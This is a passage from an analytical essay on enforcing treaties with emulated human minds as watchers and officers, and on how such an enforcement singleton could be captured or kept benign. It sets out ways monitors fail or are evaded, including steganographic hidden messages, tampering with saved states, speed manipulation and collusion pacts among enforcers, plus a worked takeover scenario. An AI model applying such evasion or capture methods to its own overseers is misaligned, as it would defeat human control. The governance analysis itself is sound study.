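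Emulated residents may not need live watchers. Examiners could save a resident's state each morning, log every input it received that day, and rerun any hour that later looked suspicious. If the log included any random numbers the software used, the rerun would match the original exactly. Storage would be expensive, but examiners would need computing power only for the hours they chose to check.

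### What the Stasi missed

The Stasi, the East German secret police, came closer to Shulman's ratio than almost any other security service. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and, on the usual estimate, about 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one full-time employee for every 180 residents, or one employee or informer for every 59. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk puts the number of informers nearer 110,000, which would make the combined ratio one for every 82.

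A government would need about 137 million watchers to match the higher ratio worldwide. That is less than 4 per cent of the world's human workforce, but running that many spiking-network emulations would take about 1,400 times the computing capacity of 2026.

Even with so many watchers, the Stasi missed people it was looking for. In July 1979 the Strelzyk family tried to fly to West Germany in a home-made hot-air balloon and came down just short of the border. The Stasi found the balloon, began a large search and published pictures of objects left at the site. Meanwhile the Strelzyks and their friends, the Wetzels, bought cloth in small amounts from shops in many towns and sewed another balloon. In September all eight flew across the border.

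The Stasi, by contrast, failed in 1989 despite knowing a great deal about the people who were bringing the government down. It had informers throughout the opposition, and two of the men who led new opposition parties that winter, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, turned out to have worked for it. This knowledge was useless once nobody was willing to use force against the opposition.

### A tag on everyone

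*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) gives the best-known argument for watching everyone. *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A world is vulnerable if its urn contains a black ball. According to the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom counts a civilization as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

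One example of a black ball is a method that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. If even one person in a million wanted to use it, police who acted only after a crime would be too late. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that transmits encrypted sound and video. Software flags suspicious behaviour to "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send someone to intervene.

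According to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a press account of the scheme, Bostrom calculated that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. Tagging eight billion people at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion.

Bostrom may not intend the scheme as a proposal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a reader calls it an extreme hypothetical and predicts that people will report it as a policy recommendation anyway.

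Other critics question whether the danger is real. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, and says he has not seen a data series showing such a trend. He also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", since extreme but unlikely scenarios can support either more government or less and are hard to weigh against each other. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea.

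Surveillance may also be the wrong remedy. Vaccines, protective equipment and drugs could reduce the danger from home-made pathogens without anyone wearing a camera. Being watched all day might also turn some people against the government and add to the small number who want to do great harm.

### What emulated officers would change

If a human freedom officer cost $14,000 a year, a budget of $140 a year per person would pay for one officer per hundred people, with nothing left for tags. Since officers work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, only one would be on duty for every 420 people.

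At 2026 prices of roughly $2 an hour for each H100, a spiking-network watcher running on a thousand chips would cost $2,000 an hour, so $140 would buy about four minutes of watching a year. The price of computing would have to fall nearly 300-fold to compete with a human officer paid $7 an hour, which would take another nine to sixteen years at the rates Sandberg and Bostrom found.

Emulated officers would have a clearer advantage in discretion. A human officer who sees a minister visit a lover might blackmail him, sell the video or gossip about it for years. An emulated officer would forget the visit at the next reset, as Shulman's treaty inspectors would.

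A watcher with no memory of previous days doesn't know what is normal for the person it is watching. If a retired chemist buys fertiliser, a watcher who knows about her garden will ignore it, while a new one may send the police. The government can give each new watcher a file on her, but then the file holds the private details a watcher would otherwise remember, and someone can steal or misuse it. Shortening the file would reduce what a leak reveals but cause more false alarms.

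Copies of one template would also share its prejudices. If the template finds a regional dialect threatening or does not recognise a religious ceremony, every officer copied from it will make the same mistake.

### Work inside computers

A tag can record a chemist mixing powders, but it is much less useful against an emulated researcher, who works inside a computer. Nobody outside the building can tell whether the machines are running accountants or weapons designers, because both use electricity and give off heat in the same way. To find out, inspectors have to know the building exists, get in, and examine the software.

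Cheaper emulations would help both the watchers and those hiding from them. The table compares the number of watchers the world could run with the size of a secret team of a hundred researchers. It assumes that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| FLOPS per mind | Watchers the world could run | Chips for 100 secret researchers | Power the secret team would use |
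|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Drexler's figure) | 100 million | 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking network) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10²² (electrophysiology) | 10 | 1 billion | 1,400 gigawatts |

If an emulation needs 10²² FLOPS, nobody could hide a team of a hundred, because it would use more than a third of the world's electricity. At 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the team would need a large data centre, which satellites and power companies could probably spot. At 10¹⁵, a small office building would be enough. So governments could run huge numbers of watchers only at about the time when cheats no longer needed conspicuous buildings. This supports Bostrom's doubt, at least for work that needs only computers.

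Counting chips is one way to find hidden machines. If the world had 100 million H100 equivalents and governments could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing million could run a thousand spiking-network emulations, ignoring memory limits. Some of the missing chips would be broken or in storage, and inspectors would have to find out which. Inspectors could also compare the records of chip factories, shippers and power companies. Emulations would suit this work because it requires more patience than brilliance.

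Adding staff helps less against encryption. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key could have any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. If all the world's AI chips together tried 10²³ keys a second, far faster than they really could, trying every key would take more than 100 million years. A million emulated eavesdroppers could not read the message any better than one could.

To read an encrypted message, the watchers would have to see it before the sender encrypted it or after the recipient decrypted it. A tag that recorded a human's screen and voice might do this. For emulations, the authority would need access to the computers that ran them, or a rule that all communication software must give it a key. Anyone who stole that key could read everyone's messages, including those of the inspectors' own governments. People can also hide a message inside an ordinary one, for example in tiny changes to the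 colours of a photograph, so that the watchers do not know there is anything to decrypt.

### Eight million suspects a day

Suppose that 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are secretly breaking a treaty. Watchers judge each person once a day and are wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, whether the person is guilty or innocent.

Suppose emulated watchers check eight billion people every day, 1,000 of whom are violators, and judge each person correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. On an average day they will flag 999 of the violators and eight million innocent people. Only about one in 8,000 of those flagged will be guilty, and an innocent person can expect to be flagged about once every three years.

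A second opinion helps a lot if it is independent of the first. The table shows what happens if the government keeps only the suspects whom every watcher flags.

| Independent watchers | Innocent people flagged | Violators flagged | Chance that a suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000,000 | 999 | 0.01 per cent |
| 2 | 8,000 | 998 | 11 per cent |
| 3 | 8 | 997 | 99 per cent |

But copies of the same mind watching the same video would not make independent mistakes. Suppose each later watcher has a 10 per cent chance of repeating an earlier watcher's mistake about an innocent person. Two further opinions would reduce the eight million only to 80,000, and about one suspect in 80 would be guilty. Watchers from unrelated templates would do better, especially if they looked at different evidence, such as purchases instead of video. An innocent person who behaves like a weapons maker,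 perhaps a novelist researching a plot, may still mislead all of them.

The government could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. This would reduce false alarms but also mean missing more violators, and with a black-ball technology a single missed violator might cause a catastrophe. If there were 1,000 violators and the watchers had a daily miss rate of 0.1 per cent, they would miss one a day on average. They would catch most of these the next day, unless the violators had escaped notice by hiding their work well.

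### Dangerous inputs or everyone

Treaty members do not have to watch everyone if the banned activity requires something rare. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. If inspectors judged each of these every day and were wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, they would raise about one false alarm a day, which they could investigate thoroughly. Judging all eight billion people every day at the same error rate would raise about eight million.

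Bostrom's examples of dangerous technologies differ in how much watchers would need to see. New weapons that favoured whoever struck first could start an arms race, but probably only a few states could build them, so inspectors could concentrate on factories, test ranges and military laboratories. If a profitable industrial process did terrible damage worldwide, inspectors might measure the damage, for instance in the atmosphere, and trace it to its source. Only the third example, a way for anybody with basic training to make a deadly pathogen, might require watching everyone.

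| Treaty rule | What inspectors could watch | When that would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| No new nuclear weapons | Uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors | Someone finds a way to make a bomb from common materials |
| No unlicensed brain scans | Scanners and the laboratories that own them | Cheap scanners come onto the market |
| Limits on the number of emulations | Chip factories, large computers, power stations | An ordinary computer can run an emulation |
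| No home-made pathogens | Companies that sell DNA made to order | People can make the DNA themselves |
| No research into a banned idea | Everyone capable of the research | It would need universal surveillance from the start |

Watchers could check for Hansonian competition, in which clans copy themselves without limit, the same way they check rules on numbers, because a large population of emulations needs a lot of hardware. Small-scale illegal copying is harder to detect this way. A thief who runs one stolen engineer needs only enough hardware for one emulation, and nothing goes missing from any inventory when the engineer is copied.

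Input controls would therefore be strongest in the first years of emulation, when each copy still needed a data centre, and would weaken as computers improved. Governments could delay this by capping the computing power of privately owned machines. As long as the cap held, inspectors would have to watch a small number of chip factories but not people's homes.

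## Who controls the enforcers, and what makes a singleton benign or captured

Inspectors who find a banned computer still need somebody to shut it down. If a private citizen owns it, the local police can do that. If it belongs to a state with its own army, the other treaty members must either fight that state themselves or have an enforcement body strong enough to force members to meet their obligations. Whoever controlled such a body could also use it against the members.

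### An enforcer stronger than its members

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepts that many treaties need no enforcement body, because members can punish a cheat by withdrawing. If cheating would put a member beyond such punishment, he suggests an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against one or several signatories. He concludes that if the treaty concerns the vital security of rival states, the agency would in effect have to be a singleton.

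He recognises that the parties would have to trust this agency, and proposes that they jointly oversee its design. If they had very good methods for choosing an agent's motives, each party might then be confident that the agency would enforce the treaty fairly.

This assumes that every party can judge the design. A small state with no emulation programme might have to approve copied officers based on brain recordings its scientists cannot read. Bostrom thinks the designers might be superintelligent by then, which would improve their chances, but copies of human officials would not be superintelligent. Joint oversight of the design also would not cover later updates to the officers, which someone would have to keep making.

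He also expects the agency to serve all the parties that "have a say in its construction", which leaves out the many people with no part in the negotiations, such as refugees, conscripts and emulated clerks. Shulman similarly draws his joint teams from the lineages of a "ruling coalition", although the teams would observe and test every citizen of the world.

### Routes to capture

Capture means control of an enforcement body by some of its staff, makers or members, who use it for their own ends. The most obvious route to capture is the choice of templates, because copies of each person chosen would fill thousands of posts. A government could nominate a secret traitor, but nominating an honest officer with convenient opinions, such as a belief that small states usually lie, would be less risky because he would have no hidden allegiance for examiners to find.

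The people who write the tests also have influence, because they can coach their own candidate and leave out situations in which he would fail. If the test writers come from one member, the others may see a perfect record and not know which situations were left out.

After the tests, someone could change the saved state. Bostrom notes in chapter 12 that operators might alter an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, and could access every part of an emulated brain directly. A captor might make a clan slightly less suspicious of one government. A digital fingerprint would show that the file had changed, but legitimate updates change the fingerprint too. Whoever holds the keys that authorise updates could therefore capture the enforcement body without replacing any officers.

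The owner of the computers could favor one clan without altering any of the emulations. He could run that clan at full speed and the other four at half speed, so that its copies always read the reports and issued orders before the others had finished thinking. An officer in a slowed clan might not notice, because his clock would slow down with him.

A member can also use loyal officers by controlling what counts as a violation. If a treaty bans "preparations for attack" and one member's lawyers decide what the phrase means, that member can send the officers against a rival that has only repaired its air defences.

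Finally, enforcers from different clans might make a pact to take power for themselves. Suppose a team has five officers, each from a different clan, and each officer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being open to such a pact. All five will be open to it in only about one team in three million, and in any other team at least one officer could raise the alarm. But copies of the same template resemble each other, so being open to a pact may be a trait of the template. If all five templates have this trait, nearly every team will contain five willing officers.

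Adding overseers mostly moves the problem upwards. For a project building superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a digital hierarchy with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. Supervisors can watch their subordinates without being seen, and can pause, delete or reset them. If every agent needs the same computing power, all the overseers together never need more than the workers do, because each layer is half the size of the one below. But a million enforcers would need about twenty layers above them, ending in a single agent. Bostrom thinks a few humans with full control of the computers might control the whole structure.

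### An attack on a body of five clans

Suppose five powers, A to E, set up an enforcement body. Each supplies one clan, every patrol includes a copy from each clan, and any copy can raise an alarm on its own. The body has 25 units of military strength, and each member keeps 10 units. A majority of the members, normally three of the five, must approve any change to the officers' saved states. A member that breaks the treaty loses its vote until it complies.

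Power A has the best brain scientists, so they prepare the yearly update that teaches the clans about new laws and machines. This year's update adds a rule that if a member shuts inspectors out of a weapons site for more than an hour, the body must disarm that member before it can use whatever it is hiding. The rule sounds sensible, and all five members approve it. A's scientists also write the tests, which include bribes, forged orders and a lockout by a guilty government, but no lockout caused by someone else.

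A then makes a secret deal with B. A few weeks later, A's hackers jam the doors and communications at weapons sites in C and D. After an hour, inspectors from all five clans raise the alarm, including the copies from C and D, who believe their own governments are cheating. The body's 25 units attack C and D, whose 20 units cannot stop them. C and D lose their votes, which gives A and B a majority of the three remaining members. They replace all five clans with copies of one officer from A. If the body has lost few units, E's 10 units now face about 25 from the body and 20 from A and B.

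Every officer in this example did his duty, and the separate alarms made the false charge more convincing. A needed just one ally because suspending two members had reduced the number of approvals required from three to two. If the treaty had fixed the number at three, A and B would have needed E as well, and E would have had good reason to refuse.

The members could also have asked scientists from another power to write the tests, or sent in a second team by another route before attacking. Either check would have taken time, and a delay would be dangerous if C really were hiding a weapon that could win a war in a day. Members can make fewer checks when their body has to act quickly.

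### How many members must agree

Members can build the approval rule into the key that authorises updates. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. If k is two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so the secret, but a line through just one of them could cross the axis at any height. If k is three, a parabola replaces the line. In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which keeps every possible secret equally likely.

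If any three of five pieces can reconstruct the key, the members can still recover it after losing two pieces, even if a thief has copied two of the other three, and the thief will not have enough pieces to use it. But the method works the same way whether members contribute their pieces willingly or because they were bribed. The members must also destroy the assembled key after each use, because anyone who kept it could use it without the others.

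The strictest rule requires every part of the key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research used this rule in its 2025 election, when three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result. One trustee permanently lost his part, so nobody could read the final tally, according to the association's notice in *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* explains that the association had considered collusion between two trustees a much greater risk than losing access to the result. The association had to repeat the election, and Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that it then decided to require only two of the three parts.

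Scher and colleagues propose a similarly strict rule in their draft treaty on superintelligence. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would take all proactive decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The council would approve challenge inspections, so an accused member might be able to block an inspection of itself. The draft partly avoids this by letting both countries pursue their own verification and enforcement in parallel.

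The table shows the trade-off for a body of five keyholders. Each is assumed to have, independently of the others, a 10 per cent chance of coming under a captor's control within ten years and a 20 per cent chance of withholding approval from any change the body needs, perhaps because of a quarrel or a lost key.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a captor controls enough keys within ten years | Chance that a needed change is blocked |
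|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 2 of 5 | 8 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 67 per cent |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes seizure about nineteen times less likely but deadlock more than four times as likely. The benefit shrinks if the keyholders share a weakness. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that one software flaw gives a thief every key at once, the chance of seizure is about 1.8 per cent when three approvals are required and still 1 per cent when all five are. Requiring all five instead of three also raises the chance of deadlock from 6 to 67 per cent.

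A larger body can reduce both dangers. With fifteen independent members and nine approvals required, the chance of seizure falls to about three in a million and the chance that a needed change is blocked falls to about 2 per cent. But there may not be fifteen independent emulation powers. If the fifteen belonged to three blocs, each voting as a unit, and any two blocs could supply nine approvals, the chance of seizure would be about 3 per cent and the chance of deadlock about 10 per cent. Both are worse than with five independent members and three approvals required.

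The treaty could also set a low threshold for stopping the enforcers and a high one for changing them. If any two of five members could suspend a clan, they could quickly stop one that had been captured. But a captor who only wanted to disable the enforcers would also need just two keys, which he has an 8 per cent chance of getting in the example.

### Dates, rotation, published minds and members' armies

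A deadlocked body with no expiry date continues under its old rules, with officers who know less and less about the world. If its powers lapse unless members renew them, a deadlock ends those powers. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the Roman Republic could appoint an emergency dictator for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once.

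Rost thinks this worked because the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Copied officers who forget each day's events would feel little of this pressure. They would also know the date only from their files, so a captor could keep them in office by falsifying it. To prevent this, each member would need to send them its own signed time signal, and they would have to stop work if the signals disagreed.

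An expiry date can end a good body as easily as a bad one. Using the figures in the table, if three of five members had to vote to renew the body every ten years, it would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving a century. If four had to agree, the chance would be about 5 per cent. A captor with enough votes could keep renewing it indefinitely.

Rotating templates makes a stolen saved state less useful. If a thief needs three months of practice on one to find a lie that works, and the body changes its templates every month, the template he practised on will have been replaced by the time he finds it. But each new template could be a traitor. If one in a hundred new templates were a traitor whom the examiners missed, a clan that used a new one every month would have an 11 per cent chance of admitting at least one in a year. The body could bring in fewer new people by drawing each month's template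 by lottery from a pool that all the members had already examined.

The members could publish the saved states, so that anyone could run a copy to test its loyalty. Small states could then hire outside experts to do the testing, but criminals would also have copies to practise on or enslave. A safer option would be for the members to give each other access to every saved state in a sealed environment, and publish only the fingerprints and the test results. Citizens would then have to rely on governments that might all prefer to hide the same fault.

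Finally, members could keep forces of their own. In the five-power example, the body's 25 units beat the 20 of any two members but lose to the 30 of any three. The body can stop a cheating member that has one ally, but a majority can overthrow it. This is less power than Bostrom thinks the agency needs, because the body would stay supreme only while most members supported it. The body and a majority of members together might meet his definition of a singleton even if the body alone did not.

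The margins are narrow. A captor who controlled the body and one member would have 35 units against the other four members' 40, but with a second member he would have 45 against 30. Two allied members could also outmatch the body if one of them doubled its forces, since together they would have 30 units against its 25. Because emulation powers could grow at different rates, the members would have to recalculate these numbers often and agree each time on who must disarm or pay for more enforcers.

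### What makes a singleton benign

A singleton that no one has captured can still do harm if it faithfully serves makers who wanted something bad. Five properties besides freedom from capture seem to matter most, and each protects against a different failure.

One safeguard is a limited mandate. In a 2005 note, Bostrom imagines a singleton that only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. Keeping the mandate limited is difficult. According to Rost, governments may give a higher authority new tasks because it did the first ones well. The authority may also exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and problems that extend beyond its mandate may give it a reason to expand. A body that enforces a ban on weapons could come to control electricity, then computers, and finally research, with a plausible reason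 each time.

The European Union gives national parliaments a way to object to this kind of expansion. If parliaments with a third of the votes complain within eight weeks that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must reconsider it. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected and the Commission withdrew its proposal. The Commission could legally have continued, and said it withdrew because member governments did not support the law. An objection to an enforcement body would have to be binding and much faster, because eight weeks would feel like about 150 years to officials running a thousand times faster than people.

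It must also be possible to amend or end the singleton without the enforcers' consent. Bostrom warns that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever. A right to dissolve it would then be worthless unless its members could still act on it, and this is the strongest reason for them to keep some forces of their own.

Drawing enforcers from more than one source protects against a single bad template only if the sources are independent. Clans from five countries provide much less protection if one company scanned them all or if they all run on one member's computers.

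People in member states need protection from their own governments as well as from the enforcers. Treaties between states normally include little about how each state treats its own people. Emulated citizens might be especially vulnerable, because a government could delete them, copy them or run them at a speed that cuts them off from everyone else.

The hardest property to secure is that the singleton answers to the people it rules. Rost examines this for a superintelligent AI with limited powers, such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans could override the AI and would have to reauthorise it from time to time. Rost sets six tests. Citizens should be able to accept the reasons for the AI's decisions, hold it to account, correct it or shut it down, and contest its power. The AI should do only what lower levels of government cannot, and its failure should not bring down everything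 else.

Rost concludes that such an AI would fail four of the six because of the gap in ability. Better institutions might limit its mandate and avoid dependence on a single system. But Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to two of the failures, citizens' inability to follow the AI's reasoning and their inability to contest its decisions effectively. Whether people could hold it to account or shut it down depends more on technical progress. Rost assumes that the AI tries to carry out its mandate, so these problems would remain even if it had the right motives.

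Emulated officials would avoid part of this difficulty. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it, and only the second kind is a permanent obstacle. An emulated judge has a human mind, so a patient reader could follow her reasoning. But at a thousand times human speed, a court could do almost three years' work in a day, and human reviewers could check only a small sample. They might employ emulated assistants, but somebody would then have to vet the assistants.

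Rost also explains why several checks can fail together. A central bank that explains its decisions poorly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor. The two checks are independent because legislators can judge the bank's results for themselves. If nobody outside the bank could do so, all the checks would weaken together. An enforcement body would have this problem if its auditors, appeal judges and police were copies of the same few people.

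One could object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so they were bound to reject a ruler whom people cannot understand. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely satisfy the accountability test. This answers the charge that the tests reject everything, but someone who judges governments only by results will still not accept all six tests. Rost considers that view the strongest case for rule by AI, and answers that people would still need an independent way to judge the results.

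### Three hard cases

A singleton could have some of these five properties and lack others. The table compares three singletons on these properties, each of which would be attractive in some respect.

| | A kind founder freezes his values | A constitution nobody can amend | A treaty among tyrants, kept faithfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | No | Yes, if the text is narrow | Yes |
| A way to amend or end it | No | No | Yes, but only for the rulers |
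| Several sources of enforcers | No | Possible | Yes |
| Protection inside member states | As far as he would have wished | As far as the text goes | No |
| Answerable to those it rules | No | No | No |

The founder of a singleton could end war and poverty, treat emulations and biological people equally well, and staff the world's police with copies of himself. If he feared that his successors would be less kind, he could have the state settle every future dispute by asking a copy of his original mind.

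*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution might protect such values from drift. It could look for copies that came to support something their less informed versions strongly rejected, or whose thoughts revealed doubts about the institution's principles. It could then redesign those copies or keep them away from whatever had changed their minds, even if what they learned would have made the founder a better man. In the extreme, it might halt any philosophical thinking that could alter its values.

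Kind people are often wrong about something important. In 1840, the World Anti-Slavery Convention in London refused to seat the women among the American delegates and let them attend only as spectators. A singleton that preserved the values the convention's majority held then would have abolished slavery everywhere, but it might still be keeping women out of politics.

Even a founder with no such blind spot would leave people dependent on his goodwill. Rost adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. By this standard, the subjects of a kind ruler they cannot remove are not free. A reader who thinks only welfare matters will be less troubled, but still has reason to worry that nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes about what welfare is.

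The founder has a serious argument for freezing some values, which is that if he froze nothing, someone worse might later freeze everything. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if there is some fixed chance each year that a society's values become permanent, this will almost certainly happen eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probability that it happens within a thousand years is 63 per cent. The paper also suggests that some stability may be needed to keep bad values out permanently.

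The founder could therefore protect the vote and the freedom to argue, and leave other questions open. A society could also make itself stable for a few decades first, then for a few centuries, and settle its values only as it became more confident of them.

A constitution that nobody can amend at least lets people know what the rules are, because its authors commit publicly to a text. Some real constitutions contain permanent clauses. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But it also provides that it ceases to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

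Human judges have also reinterpreted old texts. The United States banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in 1791, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that this ban prevented states from executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18. Copies of a judge from 1791 would probably have disagreed. An unamendable text enforced by copies of its first interpreters would be much more rigid than any constitution in history.

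The text would also not cover new inventions. Its guardians could stretch it to fit them, which would make the guardians the real legislators. They could also leave a dangerous technology alone because the text did not cover it, or block any change that might raise new questions. An amendment rule with a high threshold and a long delay would be safer than any of these. It might require four of five members to approve a change in two votes held ten years apart. A captor would then have to control four members at both votes. But with the figures in the table, the members would fail to pass a needed change nearly half the time, even if the two votes were independent.

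The treaty among tyrants has a limited mandate, several independent clans and a sound voting rule, and no one has captured it. It makes everyone safer by banning dangerous weapons and preventing wars. But its members are the rulers, so if it promises to protect each member, its rules may require the enforcers to restore a dictator whose people have overthrown him.

Austria, Prussia and Russia tried something like this in 1820. They agreed at Troppau that a state whose government had changed through revolution would lose its place in their alliance, and that they might use force to bring it back. The next year, an Austrian army overthrew the constitutional government in Naples, and in 1823 France restored the absolute rule of the Spanish king. Europe's great powers fought no war against each other between 1815 and 1854, though historians disagree about how much such cooperation contributed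 to this peace. Britain rejected the Troppau principle, and no common enforcer could compel it to accept.

A better treaty could recognise peoples rather than rulers as its members, and forbid the enforcers to act inside a state except against banned weapons. It could also guarantee the right to leave. Emigration would protect emulations less than it protects biological people, because the ruler might still have a saved copy of a dissident who escaped. The enforcers would need the power to make him hand over or erase that copy, but he could still hide another.

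Tyrants would probably refuse to sign a treaty with these protections. If they controlled the most dangerous technology, the other powers might have to choose between a treaty that left the tyrants' subjects unprotected and no treaty at all. If a freer government later replaced one of the tyrants, an expiry date would at least give it a chance to demand better terms, but the treaty might prevent such a government from coming to power.
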